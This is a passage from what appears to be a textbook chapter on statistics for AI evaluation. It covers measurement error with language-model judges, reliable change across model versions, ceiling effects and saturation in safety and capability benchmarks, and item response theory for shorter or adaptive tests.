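So far the calculations have assumed that the judge makes no difference to the comparison. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adds the judge to the formula. The study collected about 350,000 ratings of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. Nine language-model judges rated the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times each. Anand calls the SDC between two systems the minimum detectable difference (MDD):

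MDD = 1.96 × √(2E)

E = V(system × item)/I + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × item × judge)/(I × J) + V(repeat)/(I × J × R)

V is a variance component, as in the formula for G. I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and repeat ratings. A judge's general strictness cancels here, as it does in a ranking, but a judge's preference for one system does not. Only adding judges can reduce the term for this preference.

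With 30 items, one judge and one rating, the MDD ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across four sets of items from benchmarks that measure answer quality rather than safety. With unlimited items, it would still be between 0.40 and 1.09. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, going from 30 items to the full 80 lowered the MDD only from 0.63 to 0.54. Computing uncertainty by resampling only the items leaves out the judge's contribution and makes the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

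Anand then looked at improvements that published papers had claimed. Converted to the same scale, 60 of them had a median of 0.28 points. All 17 that used MT-Bench fell below its MDD of 0.54. But several choices make that threshold high:

- The panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one.
- All the items were rated under a general rubric. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, on matched material, the MDD at 30 items fell from 0.61 to 0.56.
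- The formula treats the two systems as independent draws from a varied panel, whereas papers typically compare a method with its own baseline. A judge may react to both in much the same way, and then the real error is smaller.

The comparison shows that such improvements are of the same order as the measurement error. It does not show that all 17 were illusory.

A tester with one run, several items and several judges can estimate the error in a single-run comparison, although Anand states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". With one rating per answer, variation between repeat ratings and the three-way interaction merge into a single residual, but the formula for a single-run comparison needs only their sum. Because the tester cannot separate the two, they cannot estimate how much of the error repeated ratings would remove. Having only one judge is a more serious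 gap, because the tester then cannot distinguish the judge's preference for a system from a real difference between systems.

Each repeat rating also has to be newly generated. In Anand's first attempt, the provider's software returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, so the measured variation between repeats was zero.

Few researchers publish enough for a reader to do these calculations. In Anand's audit of papers that use a judge to compare systems, about one in five stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, and fewer than half reported any uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

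### Reliable change in single items

A threshold for the total score does not show which items changed. Clinical psychologists ask the equivalent question about individual patients in a therapy trial, and they answer it with the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which divides a patient's change by the standard error of the difference, √2 × SEM. A change counts as reliable if its RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which means the change is larger than the SDC in either direction. Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf introduced the method in 1984, according to the online guide *Reliable and clinically significant change*. Their formula omitted the √2, which made the threshold about 29% too low. Christensen and Mendoza added it in 1986, according to *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025).

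Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to successive versions of language models, with benchmark items in place of patients. The items were 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, with up to ten answer options. MMLU-Pro is a capability benchmark that tests knowledge and reasoning, not safety. Cacioli compared two pairs of small open models: Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters each), and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion). Each model answered every question ten times, for 80,000 answers in all, and an item's score was the share of a model's ten answers that were correct.

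To estimate reliability, Cacioli split the ten answers at random into two sets of five, correlated the item scores from the two sets, corrected for the halved number of answers and repeated this 1,000 times. The reliability estimates ranged from 0.966 to 0.996. Cacioli used them to set one threshold for each pair of models and applied it to every item. The main analysis excluded items on which both versions scored exactly 0% or 100%.

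| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items excluded at floor or ceiling | 1,048 (52.4%) | 1,348 (67.4%) |
| Items analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Threshold for reliable change | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |
| No reliable change | 361 | 92 |

By this count, the small gains in accuracy were the net result of much larger improvements and deteriorations. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology, but in physics more items deteriorated than improved. For Qwen 3, the subject that got worse was law, so a lawyer who upgraded to it because of its higher overall score might have ended up with a worse model for legal work.

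However, Cacioli's threshold for Llama, 0.167, is too low for many items. If a model answers an item ten times and is right half the time, the item's score has a binomial standard error of √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of 0.22, so a change has to reach about 0.44 to be detectable. Item scores move in steps of 0.1, so a rise from five correct answers to seven exceeded the threshold and counted as reliable. If an item's true accuracy is 50% in both versions, chance alone produces a difference of at least two answers about 50% of the time, not the intended 5%. Even at a true accuracy of 5%, this happens about 11% of the time.

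The threshold is low because the SEM formula averages the error over all 2,000 items. More than half of these were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly in both versions, so they had no measurable error and lowered the average. Cacioli then excluded them and applied the threshold to the remaining items. Spreading the same total error over only the 952 analysed items would raise the Llama threshold to about 0.24. That is still too low for items of medium difficulty, because no single threshold suits both an item answered correctly 50% of the time and one answered correctly 5% of the time.

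Cacioli acknowledges that the error differs between items but calls the single threshold conservative, because a second analysis, with separate thresholds for different levels of difficulty, classified even more changes as reliable. That result does not establish that the threshold is conservative, because scores vary less within a band of difficulty than across the whole benchmark. If the analysis combined this smaller standard deviation with the original reliability, the SEM would shrink even if the measurements were no more precise. For items near 50%, the binomial error is larger than the single threshold allows, however the items are grouped.

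The paper's permutation test also does not show that the changes exceed chance. Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels 1,000 times and counted how many items appeared to improve or deteriorate. The 95th percentile was 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. This is almost exactly what we would expect if 426 Llama items and 560 Qwen items had changed and only the direction of each change were random (about 230 and 299). The test seems to have swapped all ten answers to an item together. If so, an item that moved by 0.2 still moves by 0.2 after the swap, and the test can show only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. Randomly reassigning each item's twenty answers to the two versions would have tested the size of the changes.

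The paper counts 591 reliably changed Llama items in its main classification (321 plus 270) but 426 in its results for the full benchmark and its effect sizes. The smaller count probably comes from a stricter threshold, since its breakdown shows no deterioration among the 454 items that Llama 3 answered correctly at most twice in ten, although a fall from two correct answers to none would exceed 0.167. Cacioli compares the larger count with the permutation limit of 229. In the smaller count, about 220 items improved and 206 deteriorated, both below the limit.

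The main finding, that many items changed substantially in opposite directions, holds under a stricter test. Among the 426 Llama items, the median change was 0.5, so at least 213 items moved by five answers or more. If none of the 952 items had really changed, at most about 40 would have moved that far by chance. Qwen's changes were larger, with a median of 0.9 among 560 items. If the 280 or more items that moved by at least 0.9 had all improved and the rest had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by more than 12 points instead of 2.8. The share of items that changed substantially for Llama is at least a tenth of the benchmark, but probably less than the 30% that 591 items would imply.

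Cacioli also compared the index with the common practice of running a benchmark once with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word fragment. For the Llama pair, single greedy runs flagged 329 items as changed, but the index classed 83 of these (25%) as unchanged. The greedy runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 items that the index classed as changed. The abstract describes the 25% as the share of unchanged items that greedy runs wrongly flag, but that share is 83 out of 1,572, or about 5%. All these rates are measured against the index, which may itself be wrong, so some of the 179 "missed" items may not have changed. But a greedy run can miss real changes, because the model may still pass an item after its chance of answering correctly falls from 95% to 60%.

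On a refusal benchmark, the same method could identify requests that a new version has become more willing to answer. The tester should compare the two versions' answers to each item with a test that allows for binomial error, such as Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts. With ten runs per version, a rise from two refusals to nine is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.006), but a fall from eight to three is not (p = 0.07). Detecting a shift of 0.2 in the refusal rate takes about 48 runs of each version if the model refuses the request about half the time. Even a correct 5% threshold will flag up to 20 of 400 unchanged items, so the tester has to rerun the flagged items or correct for the number of comparisons.

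### Ten attempts at one task

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have too few attempts for any of these refinements to help. For example, one version of a model might complete an attack on a cyber range (a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into) in three of ten attempts, and the next version in six of ten. The completion rate has doubled, yet Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −12 to +60 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very large increase. The new version would have needed nine successes in ten attempts for a p-value below 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, the tester would need about 40 attempts with each version.

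With a single range, there are no other items to pair, and more attempts would measure the success rate only on that range. Both versions might perform differently on another network. The programming experiment had a similar problem, since the number of tasks (36) limited its precision more than the number of repetitions (13) did. Failing to detect a change also implies something different in a capability test than in a refusal benchmark. A p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the new version is as limited as the old one. A developer who treated it as evidence would be most likely to miss an increase in capability when the test had the fewest attempts. Three completions already show that the older version can carry out the attack, whatever its exact success rate.

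## Floor and ceiling effects

A change can exceed measurement error only if the scale has room for it. In the running example, a version that scores 97% has barely enough room for a detectable gain, and one that scores 99% has too little. Health researchers look for this problem by counting the respondents who get the lowest or highest possible score.

### The 15% rule

By the usual rule, a questionnaire has a floor effect if more than 15% of respondents get the lowest possible score, and a ceiling effect if more than 15% get the highest. The usual source is *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), an earlier paper by Terwee and colleagues, who took their criteria from existing guidelines and consensus within their research group. The 15% is therefore a convention, and Abram and colleagues note that some authors would allow 30%.

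In *Minimal important change and other measurement properties of the Oxford Elbow Score*, Iordens, Den Hartog and colleagues (2017) are concerned about scores clustering at the extremes because the questionnaire may lack items for the best or worst conditions, and because it cannot distinguish between patients with the same extreme score. They expected most of their 100 patients with dislocated elbows to recover fully within a year, so they checked for clustering at every follow-up, since patients who score below the maximum at six weeks may reach it by twelve months. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* notes that clustering can also distort an estimate of the minimal important change (MIC). A patient who starts at the maximum score cannot record an improvement, even if they feel much better.

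The rule works poorly for benchmarks, partly because perfect scores are rare. A patient reaches the top of a short questionnaire by choosing the best answer a dozen times, whereas a model has to pass all 400 items. If every model in a pool had a true pass rate of 99% and the items were independent, only about 2% of the models would score 400 out of 400, and the rule would find no ceiling effect. The result also depends on the benchmark's length. For more than 15% of such a pool to get a perfect score, the true pass rate would have to exceed 99.5% on 400 items but only 95.4% on 40. If a judge wrongly fails one good response in a hundred, even a flawless model will get a perfect score on 400 items in only about 2% of runs.

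The other difficulty is that the result depends on which models testers include. Patients in a health study represent a population, but the models on a leaderboard are just the ones someone chose to test. If 5 of 20 models have perfect scores, the benchmark has a ceiling effect by the 15% rule. Adding 20 outdated models without perfect scores lowers the share from 25% to 12.5%, so the benchmark no longer has a ceiling effect by that rule, although it is no more useful to a developer with a current model.

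### Checks that suit a benchmark

A better count includes every model whose error interval reaches the maximum. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* made a similar count in health research, for a questionnaire about satisfaction with anti-clotting treatment. Only 10.3% of respondents had the maximum total of 75 points, so there was no ceiling effect under the 15% rule. But 43.1% scored above 69, too close to the maximum for any improvement to exceed the SDC. On the subscale for the benefits of treatment, 18.1% had the maximum and 66.4% were too close to it.

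An exact confidence interval for a pass rate never includes 100% once the model has failed an item, so a more practical check for a ceiling effect is whether a perfect score by the next version would count as a detectable improvement. In a paired comparison, the next version would pass every item its predecessor failed and still pass the rest. The exact p-value is 0.06 if the predecessor failed five items and 0.03 if it failed six. At the 0.05 level, a model with five or fewer failures is therefore at the ceiling, which is a pass rate of at least 98.75% on 400 items or 87.5% on 40. The tester can then report the share of current models at or above that rate. If the benchmark has a MIC, the tester can repeat the check with it. A model at 97% has no room for an important improvement if the MIC is five points.

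The next check is how many items distinguish between models. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help compare them. Suppose that all current models pass the same 350 of the 400 items and fail the same 8. The comparison then rests on only 42 items, and a model that passed every item passed by at least one model would score 98%. Testers should calculate the share of items that distinguish between models from current models only, because a single weak model that fails an item makes it look informative. They should also keep the items that every model passes, since a later version may start to fail them.

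The last check is whether the best models can be told apart, which requires an estimate of the error in their scores.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this last check into a number between 0 and 1, which they call the saturation index. They calculate it from a public leaderboard as follows:

1. Take the five highest scores, and call the best s₁ and the fifth s₅.
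2. Replace the number of items, n, by an effective number, n^α. The default is α = 0.5, the square root, so 400 items count as 20.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n^α].
4. Divide the gap between the two scores by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. Calculate the index: S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues label an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

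Suppose that the best model passes 97% of the 400 items and the fifth-best 94%. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Effective number of items | Standard error of the difference | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29.2 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 20 | 6.5 points | 0.46 | 0.81 | High |
| 1 | 400 | 1.5 points | 2.05 | 0.015 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever appear saturated. This is practical, but the standard error loses its usual meaning. At the default setting, the error for 400 items is more than four times the binomial error. By the ordinary formula, the three-point gap in this example is 2.05 standard errors, just past the 1.96 needed to distinguish two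 models chosen in advance, so the label "high" does not mean that the top models are indistinguishable.

Using the full item count does not fix the index, because the labels do not fit the resulting values. If five models had identical true pass rates and each answered its own sample of items, chance alone would typically produce an index of about 0.08, which counts as low. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its published index is 0.92. With the full count, the index would be 0.14, which also counts as low, even though the benchmark is plainly at its ceiling. A tester with access to item-level results does better to compare the top models directly with a paired test than to use the index.

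In their sensitivity analysis, Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index under other settings. The order of the benchmarks changed little, but most of their labels changed:

| Comparison with the default | Rank correlation | Benchmarks with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Number of items ignored (α = 0) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full number of items (α = 1) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

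Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept their label when the full item count replaced its square root, although most moved only to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore usable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, but any count of "saturated" benchmarks depends on the choice of α.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. They call it stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit. In that case, a new generation of models or a better testing procedure may spread the scores out again.

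The index does not capture this distinction. Its formula uses only the error in the top scores and the gap between them, and Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99, labelled "very high", although its top models score only about 79%. MATH-500 gets the same label with scores near 99%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but they can identify this only from the scores themselves.

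Majumdar (2026) applied the index to four types of task in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them had a high index. Majumdar suggests that writing has a lower ceiling because a good answer depends on tastes and circumstances that the prompt does not supply. The data fit other explanations equally well, such as noisy judges or a weakness that current models share. Faulty items can also hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues cite the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that the tests for many frequently failed tasks reject correct solutions.

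If the best models all stop at 90% on a refusal benchmark, the remaining items may be requests on which experts disagree, which would make 90% the effective ceiling. Alternatively, the models may share a vulnerability, in which case they can still improve. The score is the same either way, so someone has to read the failed responses to tell which explanation is right.

### How many safety benchmarks are saturated

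At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. The combined share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks tended to have a lower index, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error even when the scores are the same. Private test sets did not appear to protect against a high index, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

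These results provide little evidence about safety, because only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is clearly a safety benchmark. It covers risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks in Gringras's study of scaffolds, is a borderline case. The others mostly test knowledge, reasoning, programming and language skills. Akhtar and colleagues required a current leaderboard with several models, and they kept a benchmark from developers' reports only if at least five reports used it. Both criteria probably excluded many safety benchmarks.

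TruthfulQA has a moderate index of 0.55. The scores of its top five models span 6.7 points on 817 items. Akhtar and colleagues describe that spread as larger than the uncertainty, but they give it a standard error of 8.6 points. With the full item count, the error would be about 1.6 points and the index practically zero. The top models are therefore further apart than the index suggests on TruthfulQA, the only borderline safety benchmark for which they publish the working.

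*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on refusal. It audits HELM Safety, a collection of five safety datasets that Stanford researchers maintain, with results for 81 models in the version audited. Four of the datasets contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest) and 0.67 on HarmBench.

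A pass required the top mark from both language-model judges, so a more lenient standard would have raised the rates further. Stewart and colleagues report that almost every model passed almost every item on the three datasets. This is stronger evidence of a ceiling effect than the average of 0.93, which could hide a few very weak models or a wide spread. HarmBench lost only 2 of its 400 items when the team reduced the marks to pass or fail, probably because all 81 models had the same result on those two.

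The saturated datasets also shrink differences in the overall HELM Safety score, which averages all five datasets. If the other four scores stay the same, a ten-point gain on HarmBench raises a plain average by only two points. When two models are two points apart overall, the overall score therefore doesn't show whether they differ widely on HarmBench, the only refusal dataset that still separates them.

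The closed models that matter most to many users, which are available only through their developers' services, are closer to HarmBench's ceiling than the overall average suggests. They averaged 0.776, compared with 0.507 for models with openly available weights. Some of the remaining room for improvement has little to do with refusing dangerous requests, because a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text and HarmBench as a whole measures more than one property.

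Stewart and colleagues limit their finding to these 81 models. The three saturated datasets might still distinguish between weaker models, such as small ones that hobbyists have retrained to refuse less.

### What a benchmark can still register at its limits

A refusal benchmark at its ceiling cannot show further improvement, but it can still detect a small decline. If version 1 refuses all 400 requests and version 2 refuses 394, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, so a loss of 1.5 points is detectable. In the running example, where scores were in the middle of the scale and the versions disagreed on 10% of the items, a change had to reach 3.1 points to be detectable. Developers therefore have good reason to keep running a saturated refusal benchmark on each new version, to check that earlier gains have not been lost.

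However, items that every model passes are easy, and a model can become considerably less safe before it starts to fail them. Item response theory measures changes in ability by changes in the odds of passing. Suppose that further training cuts a model's odds of refusing each harmful request by two-thirds. On items it used to refuse 67% of the time, the refusal rate falls to 40%. On items it used to refuse 99.5% of the time, the rate falls to 98.5%, so failures rise from about two in 400 to about six. Four extra failures are not a detectable change (p = 0.125). A clean result on a saturated benchmark rules out a collapse in refusal, but it is weak evidence against a moderate decline on harder requests.

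On a dangerous-capability test, the ceiling is the more serious limit. Developers use these tests mainly to argue, from a low score, that a model is too weak to do a certain kind of harm. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer rule out the danger or show whether the next version is more capable. The high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because real attacks may be harder than the test tasks.

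A scale without a formal maximum can still have a ceiling. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The definition sets no upper limit, but METR can only place a horizon if it has tasks long enough for the model to fail often. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it reports the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as at least 16 hours. A later model with twice the horizon could get the same result, and anyone relying on the measurement to detect a rise in autonomy would miss the increase.

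A model that fails every task in a capability test is at the floor, so its score has the whole scale left to rise. However, the score does not show any progress the model makes before it completes its first task.

### What a perfect score proves

A model that passes all 400 items may still fail on other prompts of the same kind. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of seeing no failures in 400 independent items is (1 − f)^400. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 0.75%, so that is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would fail to refuse 7,500 of every million such requests. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of items, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 items without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

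The difference between a perfect score and a near-perfect one is smaller than it looks. A model that fails two of 400 items scores 99.5%, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, roughly twice the bound for a perfect score. Two failures could easily result from an unlucky draw of items.

The bound of 0.75% also requires independent items and a judge that catches every harmful response. If the 400 items are 40 harmful requests in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a request are correlated at 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The benchmark is then equivalent to about 108 independent items, and the bound rises to 2.7%. If all ten wordings of a request always pass or fail together, there are only 40 independent items and the bound is 7.2%. A tester with a perfect score cannot tell which figure applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. If the items are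 independent but the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, the bound doubles to 1.5%.

Running the same items more times does not lower the bound, because it adds no new prompts. The bound also does not cover prompts unlike those in the benchmark. It holds only if the items are a random sample of the requests a model will face, but someone who wants a harmful answer rephrases the request until one version works.

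The same calculation applies to a capability test in which the model never succeeds. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, someone who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

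## Measuring change after a benchmark has saturated

A developer whose refusal benchmark has reached its ceiling can try to learn more from the existing items or add harder ones. Item response theory (IRT) helps with both because it estimates how difficult each item is, and therefore how much an answer reveals about the model.

### How much one answer reveals

Most IRT work on safety benchmarks uses the two-parameter model. It gives the probability P that a model with ability θ passes an item:

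P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. On a refusal benchmark, "ability" means only the tendency to refuse requests like those in the items. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability of passing rises around b. When a is 1, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

The information in one answer is

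I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, an item the model has even odds of passing provides 0.25 units of information. An item it passes 97% of the time provides 0.029, so almost nine such items provide as much information as one at even odds. A common rule, according to *Efficiency*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, is to stop testing once the standard error is at most 0.3. That takes 45 items at even odds, or 382 items that the model passes 97% of the time.

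The table applies this to a 400-item benchmark whose items are all equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. The thresholds assume that the two versions answer separate samples of items.

| Pass rate | SDC in percentage points | SDC in units of ability | Change in the odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6.5 | 0.29 | 1.3-fold |
| 97% | 2.4 | 0.81 | 2.3-fold |
| 99.5% | 1.0 | 1.97 | 7-fold |

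Measured in points, the smallest detectable change (SDC) shrinks towards the ceiling. Measured in ability it grows, because each point near the ceiling stands for a larger change in the model. (The last row is only approximate, since the normal approximation is poor when a model fails two items.)

These figures assume binomial error. If the noise in a score is instead constant across the scale, as it might be when it comes mainly from the judge or the scaffold, precision falls faster as scores approach 100%. An ability estimate good to within 0.75 points at a score of 50% would then be good only to within about 4 points at 95%, compared with 1.7 points under binomial error.

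A benchmark designer can delay the problem by varying the difficulty of the items. Suppose the 400 items are spread evenly over eight units of difficulty instead of all being of middling difficulty. The standard error for a middling model rises from 0.10 to 0.14, but for a model that would pass 97% of the equally difficult items, it falls from 0.29 to 0.18.

### Stretching the top of the scale

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their ability estimates ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues describe this as a finer ranking of the safest models.

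Most of that spread comes from stretching the scale. Converting pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% to log-odds, without any IRT, puts them 3.8 units apart. Those two models were already easy to tell apart, since one failed 43 items and the other failed one. A model with three failures and a model with one are 1.1 units apart, but chance could easily produce that difference. The ability estimates also ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

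IRT can rank two models differently from their pass rates when they fail different items. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Suppose that version 2 newly passes 12 items with a discrimination of 0.5 and newly fails 12 with a discrimination of 2. Its pass rate stays the same, but its estimated ability falls. This drop does not show that the model has become less safe, because discrimination does not measure how harmful a request is.

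### Short tests and adaptive tests

If a few items carry most of the information, testers can leave out the rest. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Item discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. A factor analysis suggested that the benchmarks measure three properties: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm. For each property, they built a fixed 25-item test and checked how well it reproduced full scores for models they had not used to choose the items.

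The typical error was 4.7 points for refusal strictness, 4.1 for truthfulness and 6.5 for contextual harm, compared with 6.2, 4.8 and 6.7 for 25 random items. If the errors for two versions of a model were independent, a typical error of 4.7 points would mean a smallest detectable change (SDC) of about 13 points. Errors for successive versions are probably positively correlated, which would lower that figure. Even so, a test of this length is suited to ranking very different models, not to confirming a three-point gain.

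An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. It starts from a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough. About ten adaptive items reproduced scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another refusal benchmark) and OR-Bench-Hard (which tests for over-refusal) with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the reduction in error was 4–21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. On a composite of all eight, adaptive selection had less error at every length tested, and 25 adaptive items matched about 55 random ones.

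Spagliardi and colleagues measured success by rank correlation with the full benchmark, using ten held-out models at a time. The table gives the number of adaptive items they needed for a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation they got with the same number of random items.

| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
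| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found that randomly selected items did at least as well as adaptively selected ones, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection did better. The two teams used different models, subsets of the items and measures of success, so their results don't strictly conflict. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 at 3,000 items. On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at around 50 items, which Spagliardi and colleagues attribute to the benchmark having few highly discriminating items.

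Both teams set out to reproduce the full benchmark's results with fewer items. If the full benchmark can't separate the best models, even a short test that reproduces its results perfectly can't separate them. Suppose a model passes 350 of 400 items 99.5% of the time, 40 items 97% of the time and 10 items 70% of the time, all with a discrimination of 1. The ten hardest items supply 42% of the information, so using only those saves a lot of testing. But they estimate the model's ability with a standard error of 0.69, and using all 400 items only lowers it to 0.45. No selection from these items can lower it further, because the pool has too few hard ones.

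The fixed tests can also miss a decline, since both teams left out the items that every model passed.

The choice of items depends on the models used to calibrate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. With ordinary estimation, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Statistical priors that shrink extreme estimates raised this to 68% and 76%. Many items had therefore looked discriminating partly by luck. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which psychometricians developed the standard estimation methods. Items that suit today's models may also be too easy for the next generation, which would make change harder to measure.

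The way benchmarks are combined also affects how accurately a short test can rank models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and 25 adaptive items recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is easier to measure because all three parts reflect strictness, but a developer who tried to maximise it would get a model that refuses too much.

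### Reading the transcripts of passed items

Two models that pass the same item may have solved it very differently. The transcript records the model's reasoning, tool calls and messages, and a judge can compare these even when the pass rates are equal. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether such comparisons can predict a model's ability on harder items. They simulated saturation with past models:

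1. They grouped models by half-year of release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references, and eight from the next were the targets.
2. They called an item saturated if the three most capable reference models all solved it.
3. They fitted an IRT model to the remaining, harder items and took the resulting abilities as the truth to be predicted.
4. They showed a language-model judge pairs of transcripts from up to 100 saturated items and asked which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities were known, served to convert the judge's preferences into ability estimates.

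The judge saw only transcripts of correct solutions. Including failed solutions would have let it use the same information as a pass rate, and a fully saturated benchmark would have none to include.

For 16 target models across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the mean squared error in estimated ability was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the average ability of the reference models. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.51 and 1.17 in units of ability, so the baseline's typical error was 2.3 times as large. Neither scoring transcripts one at a time nor predicting ability from their length and style beat the baseline significantly.

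The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones. In coding, the paper's ability estimates imply that roughly three-quarters of the baseline's error comes from the average improvement between half-years. A forecaster who guessed that average correctly, but could not tell one new model from another, would have had an error of about 0.36. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.14 in coding, so it seems to distinguish both individual models and generations.

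The estimates are still too imprecise for most comparisons between versions. If errors are independent and typically 0.51, two estimates must differ by about 1.4 units for a change to be detectable. In coding, the threshold would be about 1.0, close to the average gain from one half-year to the next. A judge that directly compared transcripts from two new versions might detect smaller changes, but the researchers compared targets only with reference models.

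The method failed badly when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three target models without such reasoning and 6.20 for five with it. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability, and hiding the reasoning text reduced the squared error only to 3.37. This error is especially serious in a test of dangerous capabilities because it understates the models that have improved most. Results were better for six recent closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, with the reasoning hidden for all models, pairwise judging beat the baseline on every one of the six.

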